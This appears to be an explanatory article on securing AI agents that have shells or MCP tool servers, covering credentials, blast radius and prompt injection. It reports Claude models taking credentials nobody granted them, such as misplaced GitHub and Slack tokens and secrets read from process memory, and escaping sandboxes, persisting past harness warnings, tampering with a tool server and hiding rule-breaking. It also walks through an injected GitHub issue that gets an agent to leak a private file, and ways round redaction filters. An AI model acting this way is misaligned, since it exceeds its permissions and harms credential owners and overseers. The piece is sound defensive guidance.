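# Giving an AI agent a shell or a constrained MCP server: credentials, blast radius and prompt injection

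## Agents, shells, tool servers and credentials

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, querying databases, changing code or sending mail. To act on an outside service, an agent needs a way to issue operations and usually a credential, a secret that proves to the service whose account a request comes from. Developers supply the operations in two main ways. Some give the agent a shell, the text interface through which people and programs run commands on an operating system. Others connect it to a tool server, a separate program that offers a fixed list of operations, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard first released in November 2024.

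The choice between a shell and a constrained MCP server matters for security because agents read text from strangers, who can put instructions in it. How much harm those instructions can cause depends largely on where the credential is kept and what it permits.

### One turn of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. The program around it, the harness, turns some of that text into action. Before each step, the harness assembles the context, which consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness carries out the call and appends the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. Model Context Protocol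 (2026), the project's own overview, describes the same sequence, with the application routing each call to the right server. The loop ends when the model produces an answer without a tool call.

Suppose a user has told an agent to label each new bug report on a code-hosting service such as GitHub, where people post reports as "issues" on a project's page. The model first emits a call to fetch issue 214. The harness makes the request, receives the title and body, and adds them to the context. The model then emits a second call to add the label "bug". The harness adds the service's confirmation to the context, and the model finishes with a one-line summary.

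In this exchange, the harness, or a program it starts, makes every request to the service, so a developer can in principle keep the credential where the model never sees it. But the result reaches the model as text in the same context as the user's instructions. A harness can mark the body of issue 214 as tool output, and developers can train a model to give such output less weight than the user's words, but neither measure guarantees that the model will treat the issue as material to sort rather than as instructions to follow.

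### One open operation or a list of narrow ones

A shell tool offers the model a single operation: run this command. Its argument is a string, and for the labelling step the string might be

```
gh issue edit 214 --add-label bug
```

where `gh` is GitHub's command-line program. The same tool would accept `gh repo delete`, or a command unconnected with GitHub that lists the files in a home directory or downloads a script and runs it. A harness can inspect the string beforehand, but one command may start programs that start others, and the string alone does not always show what they will do. *MCP deep dive*, a lesson in an online course for agent developers, notes that command-line tools run with the user's ambient permissions. These cover everything that the account running the agent may already do, whether or not the task calls for it.

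With an MCP server, the list comes first. The client software sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a name, a description and an input schema for each tool. The schema states formally which arguments the tool takes and of what type. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these messages, the example is a weather tool with one required argument, a location, of type string. A server for the bug-sorting agent might offer a tool named `add_label`, and the call would then look like this, with the protocol's routine fields left out:

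```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "add_label",
            "arguments": {"issue": 214, "label": "bug"}}}
```

A call to a tool that is not on the server's list produces an error. Servers must also validate the arguments. If the list contains no operation for deleting a repository, and no other tool is broad enough to do it, the model cannot delete one through that server, whatever its input contains. The model cannot change the list, but whoever runs the server can, and the server may return different lists to callers with different permissions.

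Typed arguments restrict an operation only as much as the types themselves do. Another example in the specification, a tool called `execute_sql`, takes a region and a database query as plain strings, and the query can be anything the database's language can express. A server could also offer a tool that runs shell commands. Whether a server is constrained therefore depends on the tools it offers, not on MCP itself.

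Many agents have both kinds of access. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a shell tool and connects to MCP servers. Developers still disagree about which to use for which job.

### Hosts, clients, servers and transports

MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that the user runs, such as Claude Code or the code editor Visual Studio Code, and it serves as the harness. A server is a program that offers tools. The host creates a separate client for each server to maintain the connection. If Visual Studio Code connects to one server for Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and another that reads local files, it creates two clients.

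Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host, and that each server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into other servers. The host also enforces security policy and obtains the user's consent. However, results from every server enter the same model context, so text from one server can influence a call to another. The specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and when an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to refuse.

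The client and server exchange messages over one of two standard transports, and messages have the same meaning on both, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026). Local servers use stdio. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client starts the server as a subprocess, writes each message as one line to the server's standard input and reads the replies from its standard output. Remote servers use the other transport, which Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* defines. Such a server runs as an independent process at a single web address, can handle many clients and receives each message as a separate HTTP request.

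The main question for credentials is where the server runs. A local server launched by a client runs with the client's privileges, as Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns, unless someone confines it. If the agent also has a shell, the shell and the server may well share a machine and a user account. A remote server keeps its files and memory on another computer. The name of the transport does not always show where a server runs, since an HTTP server can also run on the user's own machine.

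Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a revision on 28 July 2026 that removed the opening handshake and sessions of earlier versions, so each request now carries the protocol version and client capabilities the server needs to process it. HTTP requests also include the method and tool names in their headers, so a gateway between client and server can allow or refuse a call to a particular tool without parsing the message body.

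### API keys, OAuth tokens and bearer tokens

An API key is a long random string that a service generates for an account or a project. A program sends the key with each request, and the service looks up whose it is. Many keys stay valid until someone revokes them.

OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. The user signs in at an authorization server and approves the request, and the server issues the program an access token. The token's scopes define the kinds of action it permits. A program whose token has only the `files:read` scope is refused if it tries to write a file, and may then request a token with wider scope. Access tokens commonly expire, and the authorization server may also issue a refresh token that the program can use to get new ones. A stolen refresh token may therefore be more useful to a thief than a stolen access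 token.

API keys and ordinary OAuth access tokens are both bearer tokens, meaning that they work for whoever presents them. Over HTTP, an MCP client sends its access token in an `Authorization: Bearer <token>` header. The server checks that the token is valid and covers the request, but not who is presenting it. Anyone who copies the token has the same access as the program it came from, until the token expires or someone revokes it.

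Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires an MCP server to accept only tokens issued for that server and forbids it from passing them on to another service. A remote server that labels GitHub issues for an agent therefore involves two separate credentials, one for the client to access the MCP server and another for the MCP server to access GitHub. The agent's side never needs to hold the GitHub credential.

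The MCP specification makes authorization optional and only recommends its OAuth rules to HTTP implementations that support authorization, although *MCP deep dive* describes OAuth 2.1 as mandatory for HTTP servers. The rules do not apply to local stdio servers, which should take their credentials from the environment. In practice, this often means environment variables, which are named values that a process receives when it starts. The secret is then on the same machine as the agent, where a shell can often read it.

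The same lesson reports that over half of 5,200 open-source MCP servers relied on long-lived static keys, and about 8.5 per cent used modern methods such as OAuth. It does not identify the analysis behind those figures, so they are at best a rough indication.

### Prompt injection, confused deputies and blast radius

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Security researchers often call this form "indirect", to distinguish it from hostile text typed straight into the prompt. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) attribute the weakness to the fact that language models process instructions and data through the same pathway, whereas conventional security keeps them separate. The least capable attacker they consider has no access to private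 repositories and can only place content where an agent will find it, in an issue, a code comment or a web page.

Filters that look for injected instructions have done badly against attackers who adapt to them. Maloyan and Namiot tabulate another team's tests of six such defences, whose reported bypass rates were all below 12 per cent but rose to between 78 and 93 per cent under adaptive attack. The literature they reviewed runs only to the end of 2025, and newer models may resist better. Still, a designer who assumes that some injections will succeed has to consider what the agent could do next.

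A hijacked agent is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The service it calls receives a valid token and a well-formed request, and neither shows that a stranger's text prompted the request. MCP's security guidance uses the term more narrowly, for attacks that exploit a user's earlier consent to gain access through an MCP server that sits in front of another service.

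The blast radius of an agent or a credential is everything an attacker could read, change or destroy after compromising it. A credential's permissions and lifetime limit its blast radius. An agent's blast radius includes every credential it can use and, if it has a shell, every file and network address the shell can reach.

### A triage agent with a broad token

Suppose a company keeps 40 repositories, some of them private, on a code-hosting service. An agent triages the issues on one public repository, where anyone can post them. It reads each new issue, adds labels, and posts a comment if details are missing. Its token can read, write and delete in all 40 repositories and lasts 365 days.

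The agent needs much less access than this. It only has to read issues and add labels and comments in a single repository. The token's blast radius also includes the other 39 repositories and every deletion, none of which the task requires. The company may have made the token for some other purpose and reused it.

Now a stranger posts an issue that opens with a plausible crash report. Further down, the stranger writes that reproducing the fault requires the settings file from a private repository, and asks the agent to post the file's contents in a comment. If the model complies and its tools allow it, the agent fetches the file with its own valid token and posts the contents where the stranger can read them. Maloyan and Namiot describe an attack of this kind through GitHub's MCP server. The token gave blanket access to the repositories it covered, and the agent's settings let it read files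 without asking the user.

The stranger in this example never obtains the token, and the model may not have seen it either. So keeping a secret hidden is only part of the problem, and three questions need separate answers.

If the agent can read the token, an injected instruction may lead it to send the token to an attacker, who could then use it from another computer for the rest of the 365 days. Someone would have to revoke the token to stop this, because it would still work after the agent was switched off.

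A harness or tool server may hide a token from the model but still attach it to the model's requests, so the agent can use the token's authority without seeing the token. An attacker must then act through the agent, while it is running and with the operations it has. This limits the attacker, but if those operations include deletion, the attacker can still delete a repository without stealing the token.

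To steal a private file, an attacker needs the agent to send its contents somewhere the attacker can read them. Developers can run the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach, and add egress rules, which specify the outside addresses it may contact. These rules can block a connection to the attacker's server, but the triage agent could still leak data in a comment on a public issue, because it has to post there to do its job. The rules also do not stop the agent from deleting repositories, because deletion requires only a request to the code host, which the agent must contact anyway.

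## How an agent with a shell can obtain a credential

An agent's shell commands run with the permissions of its account, so the agent can find any credential that a person logged in to that account could find with ordinary commands. Whether it looks for credentials depends on the model, the task and the text it reads.

### Where secrets lie within a shell's reach

Suppose the triage agent runs on the laptop a developer uses for work. The broad token may be in an environment variable. A program normally receives a copy of the environment variables of the program that started it, so a token loaded into a terminal reaches the harness started from that terminal, the shell the harness starts, and every command the model runs. According to *MCP server*, part of the documentation for the secrets manager fnox, an agent started from a shell with secrets already loaded can read them whatever limits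 the user has set on fnox's own tool server.

An agent can also inherit credentials in automated build workflows, where a company tests and releases software on temporary machines and gives them the keys they need. Microsoft (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the coding agent inside such workflows, could expose a workflow's secrets when the agent processed untrusted content from GitHub. The machine may exist for only a few minutes, but a key copied from it can stay valid for much longer.

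Configuration files also commonly contain credentials. Command-line programs save a login so that the user does not have to repeat it, some in a plain text file in the home directory and others in the operating system's credential store. The store encrypts the secret on disk but has to release it to the program that needs it, and some programs will print a saved token on request so that scripts can use it. Software projects' own settings files often contain database passwords. Old copies and backups of any of these files contain the same secrets.

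Shells usually save the commands a user types, so a password typed as part of a command may still be in the history file months later. A program with detailed logging turned on may also record whole requests, including the header that carries the token, and a crash report may include the environment variables. People who are careful with the file that originally held the credential may not know the log exists.

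Even if a program fetches a key from a well-protected store and never writes it to disk, the key is in the program's memory while in use. Operating systems have interfaces that debuggers and monitoring tools can use to read other processes' startup arguments, environment variables and sometimes memory.

Finally, a key compiled into a small command-line program is not safe from an agent that has a general shell. A company may write such a program and give it to the agent in the hope that the agent can use the service without learning the key. The program might offer only two operations, adding a label and posting a comment, which makes it look much like a constrained tool server.

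### Why a key hidden in a tool does not stay hidden

The argument against the compiled tool has three premises:

1. A tool that the agent starts from its shell runs with the agent's privileges.
2. To authenticate to the service, the tool must at some point hold the secret in usable form.
3. A user can normally inspect his own files and processes.

If all three are true, the secret is at some point inside a file or process that the agent's account can inspect, so the agent can obtain it.

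Encrypting a bearer token inside the program does not protect it from an agent with the same privileges. The program has to send the full token in the request, because the service compares it with the one it issued or checks its signature. The program must therefore contain, or be able to fetch, whatever decrypts the token, and the agent can follow the same steps.

Compiling makes those steps harder to follow because it turns source code into machine instructions and usually discards the names and comments that would help a reader. Decompilers partly reverse this, producing something close to source code. A developer can make the key harder to recover by splitting or scrambling it, but the processor must still be able to reconstruct it. The reader may not need to understand the program, since the key is in the program's memory once it authenticates.

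A hidden key therefore only delays someone who looks for it. A person with no experience of reverse engineering might give up, but a hidden key is a weaker obstacle for a current frontier model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities in a test by Anthropic. The test did not measure the recovery of hidden keys, but that task also depends on reading unfamiliar programs closely and is often easier than finding vulnerabilities.

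Compiling a key into a program still has some advantage over storing it in an environment variable, because a compiled-in key is rarely exposed by accident. A command that lists all environment variables, run to diagnose an unrelated fault, also prints any token stored in one. Compiling the key in does little to stop an agent that deliberately searches for it.

### When the argument does not hold

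Each premise has exceptions, and designs that really do keep a credential from an agent depend on one of them.

An administrator can run the tool as a background service under a different user account from the agent's, and the agent can send it requests over a local connection. The agent's account has no right to read the service's files or memory, so the agent can use the tool without reading the key it holds. This protection fails if the agent can acquire the other account's rights. On many development machines the main user can easily become administrator, and many containers (lightweight isolated environments for running software) run everything as administrator by default. The service must also have no operation that returns the key or runs a command the caller chooses.

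How well such boundaries hold against a capable model depends on how well they are configured and patched. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model given only to selected partners, reports that external testers found an early version very good at escaping a sandbox through known vulnerabilities or configuration mistakes. In a harder test, the model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with modern patches. The testers considered these results a lower bound, because the model's performance was still rising when it reached the limit on how much text it could produce. A sandbox is not the same as a separate user account, though both usually rely on the operating system to enforce the rules.

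Some operating systems restrict how processes can inspect each other, even within one account. Many Linux systems let a debugger examine only programs that it started, directly or indirectly, and macOS stops debuggers from attaching to many released applications. These limits can protect the memory of a program that was running before the agent began. They help less with a tool that the agent starts, because the Linux rule still allows the agent to inspect it. They also do not protect files, so if the tool reads its key from a file under the agent's account, the agent can read that file directly.

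The remaining exception is a key that the tool never holds. In public-key cryptography, a private key produces signatures and a matching public key checks them. The private key can stay inside a hardware device or a separate signing service, which receives data and returns a signature, so the tool can authenticate without the key entering its memory. The agent can request signatures for as long as it can reach the signer, and could use them to do harm, but it cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere later.

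Signing only helps if the outside service accepts signatures, and many accept only bearer tokens. Hardware keys may also offer less protection than they appear to. With fnox, a user can approve access at the start of a session with one touch of a YubiKey, a small hardware security key. The program then fetches all the permitted secrets in one batch and keeps them in memory until the agent disconnects. The YubiKey controls when fnox can fetch the secrets, but once fetched, they are ordinary values that can be copied.

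The second premise is also false when the agent uses a remote tool server, or a proxy that adds the real credential outside the sandbox, because nothing on the agent's side needs the secret.

### Readable, copied and sent

A credential can be exposed to different degrees, and what its owner should do about it differs too.

A secret is readable when a command running under the agent's account could open it. If nobody has opened it yet, the owner can end the exposure by moving the secret out of the account's reach, provided that no copies remain in logs, backups or history files.

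A secret is copied into the model's context when a command prints it or the user pastes it into a request. With a hosted model, it then goes to another company's computers at every later step. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code says that in local sessions, files and code execution stay on the user's machine, while the session's data travels over an encrypted connection to Anthropic's API. Many harnesses also save session transcripts, so a token that a command printed once may end up in a file that a later session or any other program on the account can read. The model may also repeat the token in commands, notes or code.

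A secret is sent when it reaches someone the owner never meant to share it with, for example in a comment on a public issue, a published software package or a request to an attacker's server. The owner then has to revoke the credential and issue a new one, because deleting the file is not enough. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* points out that a deleted secret remains in a repository's history and in any copies other people have made.

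An agent can send a secret without its value ever entering the model's context. The model can write a command that names an environment variable, and the shell fills in the value when the command runs. Developers rely on this for safety, and Cybernews recommends variables that refer to a secrets manager so that passwords do not appear in commands. But a hijacked agent could send a token the same way. A later search of the transcript for the token's value would find nothing, although the command would still be there.

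### Secrets saved in approved commands

A feature of Claude Code has moved many secrets through all of these stages, apparently without any attacker. Claude Code asks the user before it runs most shell commands. A user who is tired of the questions can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", and Claude Code then writes a rule to a file named `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project's folder. Some rules are patterns that cover a family of commands. Others record the exact command, with any password in it, as in this invented example:

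```json
{"permissions": {"allow": [
  "Bash(git status:*)",
  "Bash(load-data --user admin --password EXAMPLE-ONLY)"
]}}
```

The first rule contains nothing secret. The second keeps the password in plain text for as long as the file exists, so a developer who publishes the folder also publishes the password.

The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for copies of this file and published its results on 5 November 2026. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* gives the counts in most detail:

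| What Apiiro counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Public copies of the settings file | 104,185 |
| Repositories containing them | 103,617 |
| Copies with at least one real secret | 1,122 |
| Distinct secrets in those copies | 1,379 |
| Distinct secrets after widening the search | 2,539 |
| Repositories in the wider count | 1,994 |

The wider search added older versions of the file, a second settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved transcripts of agent sessions. About 1.1 per cent of the current copies contained a secret. Of the 1,379 secrets in them, 379 were database passwords and 122 were keys with broad rights over databases hosted by Supabase. More than a third therefore gave direct access to a database. There were also 43 logins for public servers, some for the administrator's account, 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and the package registry npm, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Most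 of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were affected.

Press reports have mixed up some of these numbers. The total of 2,539 secrets is made up of 1,379 found in 1,122 copies of the settings file and 1,160 found elsewhere. Cybernews presents all 2,539 as coming from copies of that file. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives the correct 1,160 for secrets found elsewhere but reports 1,122 secrets in the settings file, which is the number of files, some of which contained more than one secret. Menow's *Claude Code* explains that the figures of 1,379 and 2,539 overlap and should not be added together.

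Apiiro judged that the credentials were real from their format and context but did not try them, so some may have expired or been replaced before anyone found them. One organisation that Apiiro contacted confirmed that its key had been live. Menow also cautions that the study does not show that outsiders used every exposed credential. The counts therefore measure how often people published what looked like a working secret, not how often someone was harmed.

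Lakera, a security company owned by Check Point, had earlier looked for the same settings file in packages on npm, where developers publish JavaScript code for others to use. Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* explains that the file can end up in a package because Claude Code keeps it inside the project directory. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of roughly 46,500 packages included the file, and that 33 of the files, in 30 packages, held live credentials. That is about one file in 13, far above Apiiro's rate, but it comes from a small group of files in a different setting.

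UpGuard collected 18,470 Claude configuration files from public GitHub repositories to study which permissions developers grant, and described such files as not containing credentials. At the rate Apiiro found, about 200 of them would contain a secret. UpGuard was counting permissions, so its remark looks more like an assumption than the result of a search for secrets. The assumption is easy to make because neither the file's name nor its purpose suggests that it contains passwords.

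Anthropic and Apiiro disagree about how the files became public. Claude Code tries to keep the file out of Git, the system that tracks and shares changes to code. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that Claude Code adds the exclusion to the developer's personal Git settings, not to the project's own list. The exclusion therefore does not cover a copy of the project on another machine. It also does not cover a file that Git was already tracking or, according to Apiiro, a folder that becomes a repository later.

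Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News that people must have created and committed the exposed copies by hand, because the tool excludes the file when it creates it. Apiiro's data do not fit this explanation well. Cybernews reports that Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets, so the agent took part in committing the file in nearly half the cases. This does not prove that the model chose to include the file, since a developer may have told it to commit everything in the folder.

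Cherny also advised developers to use auto mode, which doesn't require them to maintain lists of allowed commands. According to iTnews, when a reader pointed out that the same exposure could happen in auto mode, he agreed and said his team would look at ways to catch such commands and add basic secret scanning. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributed it to Claude Code rather than the models. A better-behaved model would avoid some of these leaks by keeping passwords out of its commands, but Claude Code would still save any password that the user or the model included in one.

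An agent with a shell can read secrets in a settings file even if the file has never been published. Malicious programs already search developers' machines for credentials. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm packages and ran a secret scanner over its victims' files.

### Why redacting output is weak

A harness or tool can try to keep secrets out of the context by removing them from command output. For example, fnox's tool server can run a command with chosen secrets and replace each secret value in the output with "[REDACTED]" before the model sees it. In ordinary use, if a program prints its token in an error message, the token does not enter the context or the transcript.

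The replacement matches only the exact value. If the token is `EXAMPLE-123` and a command prints it backwards, the filter finds no match. fnox gives the example of base64, a standard way of rewriting data as plain letters and digits that anyone can reverse. A developer could add checks for base64 and reversed text, but there are endless ways to rewrite a string, and the agent chooses the command.

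Filtering the output also doesn't restrict what the command does. While it runs, the command has the real value and can write it to a file or send it to another computer, even if its only output is the word "done". For this reason fnox describes the arrangement as "not isolation" and recommends a credential proxy with a sandbox to users who need stronger protection. It also offers a separate operation that gives the model the value of a secret. Both operations are on by default, so a user who wants to keep values out of the conversation has to switch off the second.

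A filter of this kind recognizes only the values that the secrets manager supplied, so it would miss a token that another program left in a log file. Scanners for unknown secrets look for typical formats, such as a provider's prefix or a long random string. Apiiro ran two widely used scanners on the 1,122 files that held a secret. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643. Together they missed 215, nearly a fifth. A human-chosen password in a command can look like any other word, and a scanner can't usefully flag every ordinary word.

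Redaction and scanning are still worth having, because many leaks are accidents and they catch a good share of them. They are a poor defence against an agent following an attacker's instructions, or one that keeps trying to finish its task despite obstacles.

### Models that used credentials nobody gave them

An agent can misuse a credential even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's system cards, which report the company's tests of new models, describe several cases in 2026. In most of them, a model lacked the access it needed for a task and looked for another way to get it.

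Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes two incidents from internal use before the model's release. In one, a user asked the model to propose a code change on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched an internal system, found a GitHub token that someone had misplaced there, and used it, although it was aware that the token belonged to a different user. In the other, the model needed to look something up in the company's knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for the messaging service Slack on the computer it was running on, and used it to post the question to an automated assistant in a public channel from its user's account. Anthropic's staff had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, but not permission to post in the user's name.

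To look for more cases, Anthropic had another model check about 10 per cent of the actions that versions of Opus 4.6 took inside Claude Code during internal testing. The card reports that this check found "occasional incidents", including the aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens. Anthropic gives no rate, so the card shows only that the behaviour happened more than twice.

The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early versions of the model sometimes searched for credentials in low-level information about running processes. In several cases they inspected process memory and obtained credentials that staff had intentionally withheld, for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own API. The third premise of the argument about hidden keys, that users can normally inspect their own processes, is therefore a practical concern. Occasionally the models carried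 on after the harness had explicitly warned them not to work around an obstacle.

Two other incidents on the same card are relevant to the choice between a shell and narrower tools. In one, an early version of the model used a tool meant only for editing files to write to the input of a shell, which let it run any command. In the other, it altered the running process of an MCP server in an attempt to change the address to which the server sent data. An agent with enough access to the machine may therefore be able to change a local tool server, even if it is supposed to use that server only through its listed operations.

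Anthropic counted "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all of them with earlier versions. The count includes incidents unrelated to credentials, such as shutting down other people's jobs. The card's figure of less than 0.001 per cent of interactions covers cases in which a model broke a rule and then tried to hide it, so it is not the rate of credential misuse. Anthropic changed the model's training in response and considered the final version greatly improved, but did not think the tendencies were completely gone.

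The company is fairly confident that these models were trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden aim. The difference may not matter much to a credential's owner, because the service will record the model's actions as the owner's, whatever the model's reason for taking the token.

Newer models do this less often, at least in Anthropic's tests. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described that model as much less likely than other recent ones to act outside the boundaries it has been given. Mythos 5.2 followed in November, with figures from a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. According to Help Net Security, the models used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in the following shares of scenarios:

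| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent within one line of models suggests that training can greatly reduce the behaviour. None of the figures is a rate for everyday use, because most of the scenarios could only be solved by leaving the sandbox, which gave the models much more reason to do so than normal work would, and the test counted files as well as credentials. Even so, the newest model took something it was not supposed to use in about 56 of the 1,800 scenarios.

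The low figure for Mythos 5.2 may also be partly because the model suspected it was being tested. It expressed this suspicion more often than earlier Claude models did, as did Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. A model may behave more carefully when it suspects a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

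## What a constrained tool server changes

A tool server can limit an agent in two ways. It can hold the credential in a process that the agent cannot inspect, and it can offer fewer operations than the credential permits. A server can do one without the other. For example, a remote server with a tool that sends any request to the code host keeps the token secret but still lets the agent delete a repository. A local server whose only tool adds labels offers few operations, but it exposes the token if the token is in a file that the agent's shell can open.

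MCP guarantees neither protection, because the people who build and install a server decide where it runs, which key it holds and what its tools do. Developers can also get both without MCP, for instance with a small command-line program that sends labelling requests to a company service, as long as only that service has the token.

### Three places to run the server

Suppose the company gives its triage agent a tool server that calls the code host with the broad token. The simplest installation puts the server on the developer's own machine, with an entry like this invented one in the host application's configuration file:

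```json
{"mcpServers": {
  "issues": {
    "command": "issue-server",
    "env": {"CODE_HOST_TOKEN": "EXAMPLE-ONLY"}}}}
```

The host reads the configuration file, starts `issue-server` and puts the token in its environment. The model receives only the tool descriptions and results, so an agent with no other tools has no obvious way to get the token. An agent that also has a shell can print the file with one command.

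In April 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* that many MCP tools stored long-term keys this way. Its examples include the official servers for GitLab, Google Maps and the Postgres database. On macOS, the permissions on Claude Desktop's configuration file let every user of the machine read it. The code editors Cursor and Windsurf saved conversation logs with the same permissions, and those logs include any key a user typed into the chat for the model to pass to a server.

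A community-built server for the design tool Figma exposed its token in two ways. It accepted the token through a tool call, then wrote it to a file in the home directory that other users could read and, under some system settings, change. An attacker who could change the file could substitute a token for their own Figma account, and the victim would then save private designs to the attacker's account.

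Trail of Bits gave examples but no overall count, and the programs may have changed since. The company was mainly worried about malware, other users of the same machine and misconfigured backups. It advised services to support OAuth with short-lived tokens, and developers of local servers to use the operating system's credential store. As a last resort, users could tighten the permissions on the files. Neither a credential store nor tighter permissions will reliably stop an agent from reading the credentials if it runs under the same account as the server.

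Running the server under a separate user account keeps the shell from reading the token. The client connects to the server over a local network address or a Unix domain socket, a local connection point with its own access rights. Using a separate account takes extra work with stdio because the client starts the server.

A container can provide the same separation, but a common way of starting one puts the token in the host's configuration file, where the shell can read it. An agent with permission to control Docker can also use it to read the environment variables passed to a running container. The token therefore has to reach the container by a route that the agent's account cannot read. Stacklok's *MCP vs CLI Tools* describes one such arrangement, sold by the company, in which each server runs in an isolated container and its credentials stay in the server's own secrets store.

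Model Context Protocol's security guidance also recommends sandboxing local servers, mainly to stop a bad server from harming the user's machine. A sandbox set up for that purpose restricts the server, so it may not stop the agent from reading the server's key.

Even if the barrier holds, the agent's shell can usually contact the server, because the client runs under the same account and needs the same access. The agent could then write its own requests and bypass any approval prompt in the harness, so the server has to enforce its limits itself.

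A remote server keeps the code host's token on another computer. The user signs in through OAuth, and the client receives an access token for the MCP server. A shell may be able to read that access token, because the client has to store it. But a thief who copied it could only call the server's tools, and only until the token expired or someone revoked it. If the triage server offers only labelling and commenting on one repository, the thief gets no access to the other 39.

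| Deployment | Location of the code host's token | What the agent's shell can take |
|---|---|---|
| Local, same user | Configuration file or environment | The code host's token |
| Local, separate account or well-isolated container | Storage closed to the agent's account | No code host token, though it can call the server |
| Remote, through OAuth | Another computer | At most a token for the MCP server |

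### Narrow tools and generic tools

The triage agent needs to label issues and post comments in one repository. If the harness puts each new issue into the context, two tools are enough. The server's definition of the labelling tool could look like this:

```json
{"name": "add_label",
 "inputSchema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "issue": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
     "label": {"enum": ["bug", "question", "duplicate"]}},
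   "required": ["issue", "label"],
   "additionalProperties": false}}
```

The server reads the repository's name from its own settings and adds it to every request. Because `add_label` doesn't accept a repository as an argument, no call to it can reach another repository, even though the token would allow it. The label must be one of three words.

The issue number is an integer partly for security, because an integer cannot contain a path. If the server accepted any string and pasted it into a URL, an attacker might try a value such as `../../payroll/issues/3`. Some software resolves the `../` parts, which would send the request to a different repository. The schema only helps if the server checks arguments against it, which the MCP specification requires.

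With these two tools, the stranger's request for a private settings file fails because neither tool can read one. The stranger can still make the agent apply wrong labels or post a comment containing anything already in the agent's context.

Suppose a developer adds a third tool, `fetch_url`, so the agent can read pages that people link in their reports. If the server attaches its token to requests to the code host, the agent can use `fetch_url` to read files in all 40 repositories. Even if the server attaches no token, the agent can send data to an attacker by requesting a URL on the attacker's website that contains the data.

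The requests also come from the server's own network. Many cloud machines can fetch temporary credentials from a fixed internal address, and the Model Context Protocol's guidance warns that an attacker who can choose which addresses an MCP client fetches may obtain those credentials. That warning concerns the sign-in process, but a `fetch_url` tool that doesn't restrict addresses exposes the server to the same attack.

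A tool that accepts any database query gives an agent as much freedom to query the database as a command line does. Stacklok compares an agent that runs `psql`, the Postgres command-line program, with one that calls a `query_user` tool. With `psql`, the agent needs a database password in its environment and can run any query the account permits. With `query_user`, the agent supplies only a user number, doesn't see the password, and can look up one user at a time. A tool called `run_query` would also hide the password, but it would let the agent run the same queries as `psql`. In Postgres, a query from a sufficiently privileged account can run operating-system commands on the database's machine, so such a tool may amount to a shell there.

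In the deployments Stacklok sells, MCP solves the credential problem, as the company concludes, because the server holds the keys away from the agent. MCP doesn't solve it for a local server whose key is in the developer's configuration file.

An MCP server is constrained only if someone limits its tools. The GitHub server that Stacklok describes has 43, far more than the triage agent needs. Agentic AI Foundation's *Are MCP and CLIs Competing?* reports a talk by Nick Cooper of OpenAI, who said a complete email server could have hundreds of technically correct tools. In his view, building a server is useful because it makes developers ask what the user wants the model to do, instead of exposing everything the existing interface offers. A developer who generates a tool for every operation of that interface skips this step.

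The company should also replace the broad token with one that can only label and comment in a single repository. A bug in the server or a carelessly added tool then cannot do much more than that. Some services offer only keys with full access. For these, a tool server can add limits that the service lacks, such as letting an agent read mail but not send it.

These limits apply only to requests that go through the server. If the agent also has a shell in which the developer has logged in to `gh`, it can ignore `add_label` and use `gh` to reach every repository the developer can. One developer in a March 2026 Hacker News discussion gives an agent only a shell, a command-line wrapper for his MCP servers and the ability to write code. The servers could still keep their keys out of the agent's reach if they run elsewhere, but the agent can do anything the shell allows.

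### What MCP requires on authorization

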